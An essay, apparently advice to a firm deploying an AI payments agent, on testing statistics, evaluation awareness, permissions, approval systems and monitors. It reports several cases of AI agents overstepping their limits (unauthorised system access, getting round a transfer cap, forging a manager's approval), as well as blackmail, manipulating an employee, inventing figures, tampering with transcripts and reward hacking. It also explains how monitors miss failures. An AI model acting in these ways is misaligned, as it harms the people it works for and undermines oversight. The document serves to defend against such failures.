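Lynch and colleagues' figure of about 16% for 20 clean runs comes from a slightly different, two-sided method. With either method, 20 runs can detect a common failure but can't show that a failure is rare. Even a rate of 0.1%, which few firms would pay to verify, means about 100 failures in 100,000 sessions. That may be tolerable if the failures are curt emails, but not if they are transfers to the wrong account.

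The bounds also assume that the test runs resemble a random sample of real sessions. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 9% of sessions that mention its replacement and never in any others. If the firm tests the agent on 300 routine invoices, it will see no failures and calculate an upper bound of 1%. The firm then announces that a new accounts system will replace the agent, and the news appears in a third of all email threads. The failure rate is now 3%, which exceeds the bound because the bound applied only to routine invoices.

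Repeating one scenario 300 times has a similar weakness. It gives a good estimate for that invoice, supplier and wording, but little information about other sessions. Once the firm has compared the cues, it would learn more about the overall rate by running 300 different sessions once each.

### Why a test may not resemble real use

An agent may suspect that it is in a simulation without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to look for this unspoken suspicion. The researchers train an activation verbaliser, which describes a model's activations in words, together with a second model, which tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated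 but did not say so. This training doesn't guarantee that a description is true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

A firm that can use a model only through the developer's online service can't inspect the model's activity this way, but it can make its tests harder to recognise as tests. It could replay real email threads with the names changed, leaving in the newsletters, bad scans and software errors. As a rough check, the firm could ask another model to tell simulated sessions from real ones. If that model can do so easily, the payments agent may be able to as well.

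A model that treats a live system as a simulation can also do real damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The firm must therefore disconnect its test agent from the bank and the mail server, because telling the agent that no money will move does not prevent a real payment if the connection is live.

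Published tests can also end up in training data. The blackmail scenario has been public since June 2025, so newer models' training data may well include descriptions of it, along with commentary on what the model should have done. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on similar scenarios, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, can also make the remaining misconduct harder to detect.

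Memorised tests are a problem for agents in general. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three capable open models and three common benchmarks. The behaviour included copying solutions from memory and reasoning about hidden tests. A firm can write test scenarios based on its own work, keep them off the web and check whether its contract lets the model's provider train on them. It will need new ones from time to time, because private tests can leak too.

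Even a private, realistic test can leave out a detail that affects the model's behaviour. In early versions of the scenario about a misleading safety result, Lynch and colleagues gave a human go-between a more active part, and Claude Opus 4.5 leaked information more often. It leaked nothing in 20 runs of the final version. A firm that tested only the final version would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

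Technical settings can have the same effect. When Lynch and colleagues limited Claude Opus 4.8 to 10,000 tokens in the grading task, it gave the wrong label in 50.0% of calls. The rate rose to 74.4% with a limit of 32,000, because the lower limit had cut off some replies before the model reached a label. If the payments agent will have a high limit in use, a cheaper test with a low limit could understate how often it fails.

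### Clearer exits

If having no way out is a cue, the simplest response is to give the payments agent a way out. It could have a "refer to finance" command that always works, a named person who answers, and an instruction that it may leave a disputed invoice unpaid.

In the grading experiment, the option to decline cut Claude Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 4.4% and Claude Opus 4.8's to 16.7%, but none of the Claude models then gave the correct label. The firm might similarly see fewer improper payments but a long queue of referred invoices.

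A more precise instruction can sometimes also get the work done. Another version of the task offered no option to decline but defined "non-compliant" so that it clearly covered refusals made for ethical reasons. Opus 4.8 then gave the correct label in 92.2% of calls. Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7%, but it gave no usable label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused. A firm would have to test which remedy suits its model.

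An exit also helps only if the model uses it. Peiris cites a study of simulated international crises in which three leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the crises and never chose accommodation or withdrawal. This may be partly because stories about such crises usually escalate, though the way the game was set up could also have contributed. The firm should therefore count how often its agent uses the referral command in difficult sessions.

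### Permissions and human approval

Narrow permissions can limit harm even when nobody knows why an agent misbehaves. In the bank-transfer experiment by Yu and colleagues, the limit existed only in the instructions, and one model got round it by sending $1,000 twice. Payment software could instead cap the daily total for each supplier and reject the second transfer. A firm can also restrict what the agent reads. An agent that matches invoices to orders doesn't need the directors' correspondence, and without it the agent has much less material for blackmail.

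Permissions are less effective when the agent can influence people who have more access. Claude Opus 4.5 got round its blocked email by coaching a junior employee. A payments agent that can't approve a transfer might similarly persuade a clerk to approve it.

Human approval works only if the system enforces it. In the fraud scenario, the lawyer had demanded to approve the figure first, but the demand was just a note in the files, so nothing stopped GPT-5.5 from notifying investors. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was a cybersecurity agent. Its manager told it to ship whatever would strengthen the company's defences, then boarded a flight. The model introduced unauthorised security procedures, forged the manager's name as the approver and tried to create a record of authorisation afterwards.

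The finance manager should therefore approve payments through a login that the agent can't use, in a system whose records it can't edit. The manager also needs to see the original invoice and the supplier's existing bank details. A summary from the agent is not enough, because an agent that has made an improper payment may describe it as routine.

Approval takes time, and people who approve hundreds of routine payments a day will probably stop reading them. If each check takes two minutes, checking 100,000 sessions a year would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time employees. If the firm requires approval only for large sums, new bank details and unusual requests, and these make up 5% of sessions, the total falls to about 170 hours. The other 95% then depend on permissions, testing and monitoring.

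### Testing again after a change

Test results apply to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and memory. The firm should repeat at least part of the test when the provider updates the model, someone rewrites the system prompt or the agent gets a new tool. It should do the same after changes to any file that the agent can edit, since OpenClaw agents can change their own personality files without anyone deciding to deploy a new version.

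Changes that look trivial can matter. Cherep and colleagues describe research in which different learning algorithms performed best on two apparently equivalent versions of a task. In the payments example, the firm could keep a few hundred private sessions for routine retests and write new ones for whatever has changed. If the agent gains access to a calendar, for instance, the new sessions should include private appointments.

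### What monitors can do now

Since testing can't rule out rare failures, the firm also needs to detect them in use. The simplest monitors check the agent's actions. For example, software can hold a payment when the agent has just changed the supplier's bank details, or when two transfers on the same day add up to more than the limit. A monitor that only checks the logs overnight may find the problem after the money has been sent.

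A second kind of monitor reads the agent's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports, from AISI's tests of models before release, that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

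These trends have increased interest in monitors that read a model's internal activity. Goodfire compared this activity on simple examples of code and found a direction in it that accompanies reward hacking. In ordinary web text, the same direction responds to passages about gaming a measure, such as one about computers built to do well only in speed tests. Probes, small detectors that read this kind of signal, caught cases that monitors of written reasoning had missed. Goodfire suggests using them to pause a run and to find impossible tasks that encourage cheating. If a similar probe worked on the payments agent, a cluster of alerts involving one supplier might help the firm find a deadline that nobody could meet.

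Developers already monitor models' internal activity alongside other checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the agents it uses internally. Activation probes run first, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People respond to the findings. According to Lindsey, Anthropic runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating internal activity into text, but these are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The manufacturer would benefit from adding such monitors but would still need payment limits.

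An internal monitor also detects only what its designers trained it to detect. A probe for reward hacking might miss a threat to a supplier, and Peiris argues that monitors based on emotion vectors could miss a model calmly concealing something. Customers of a commercial model usually can't see its internal activity, so the manufacturer would depend on the model's provider to run the monitors and pass on the alerts.

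False alarms limit every kind of monitor. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 sessions contain a real failure, and that a monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless sessions. It will raise 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts will be real. A second, more careful check of the flagged sessions makes the false alarms manageable. Anthropic used a similar two-step process to search for more cases like its known security incidents. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

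Anthropic needed the wider search because an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some of the tests that had internet access, including one in which one of the four incidents occurred. A monitor can find failures only in the records it receives, so the payments firm has to make sure that every way the agent can send money or email leaves a record.

The agent must not be able to edit those records. Goodfire reports that models involved in the hack of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The firm can also compare the bank's statements with its orders without relying on anything the agent wrote. In one version of the training-job simulation, Gemini invented the figures the team expected to see, and the project lead discovered this by comparing the saved model files byte by byte.

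### Whether detailed vetting is worth the cost

Most of this testing is arguably a poor use of money. A firm can't list every possible cue or combination of cues, and models change every few months. General training can improve behaviour in situations that nobody listed, as the advice data did for Claude Sonnet 4, and strict permissions limit the damage even when training fails.

This argument is convincing for rare, severe failures. Running the ordinary session and the seven variants 300 times each would take 2,400 runs. At an invented price of $1 per run, that would cost only $2,400, and most of the expense would be in writing realistic sessions and reading transcripts. But reducing the upper bound to 0.1% for each version would take 24,000 clean runs, and the firm would have to repeat them whenever the model changed. A payment cap costs much less and doesn't depend on the firm imagining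 the right scenario.

The argument is weaker for common failures and for misconduct that permissions can't block. An agent that negotiates by email must be able to write freely, so no payment limit will stop it from threatening a supplier or misleading a colleague. The firm doesn't control the model's general training, and it can't tell from a developer's average scores whether that training covers its own accounts department. With a few hundred test runs, the firm would find a cue that causes trouble in 5% of sessions, and would also learn whether the referral command works and whether the approval system can be bypassed.

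For the payments agent, it makes sense to set limits and approvals first, then do a modest amount of testing on the cues that the firm can't remove, such as failed transfers, urgent requests and stray private information. If the agent only drafted replies for a clerk to check and send, a few dozen varied test sessions might be enough. An agent that administers the firm's computers needs much broader permissions, so the firm would have to rely more on testing and monitoring, and might reasonably decide not to deploy it yet.
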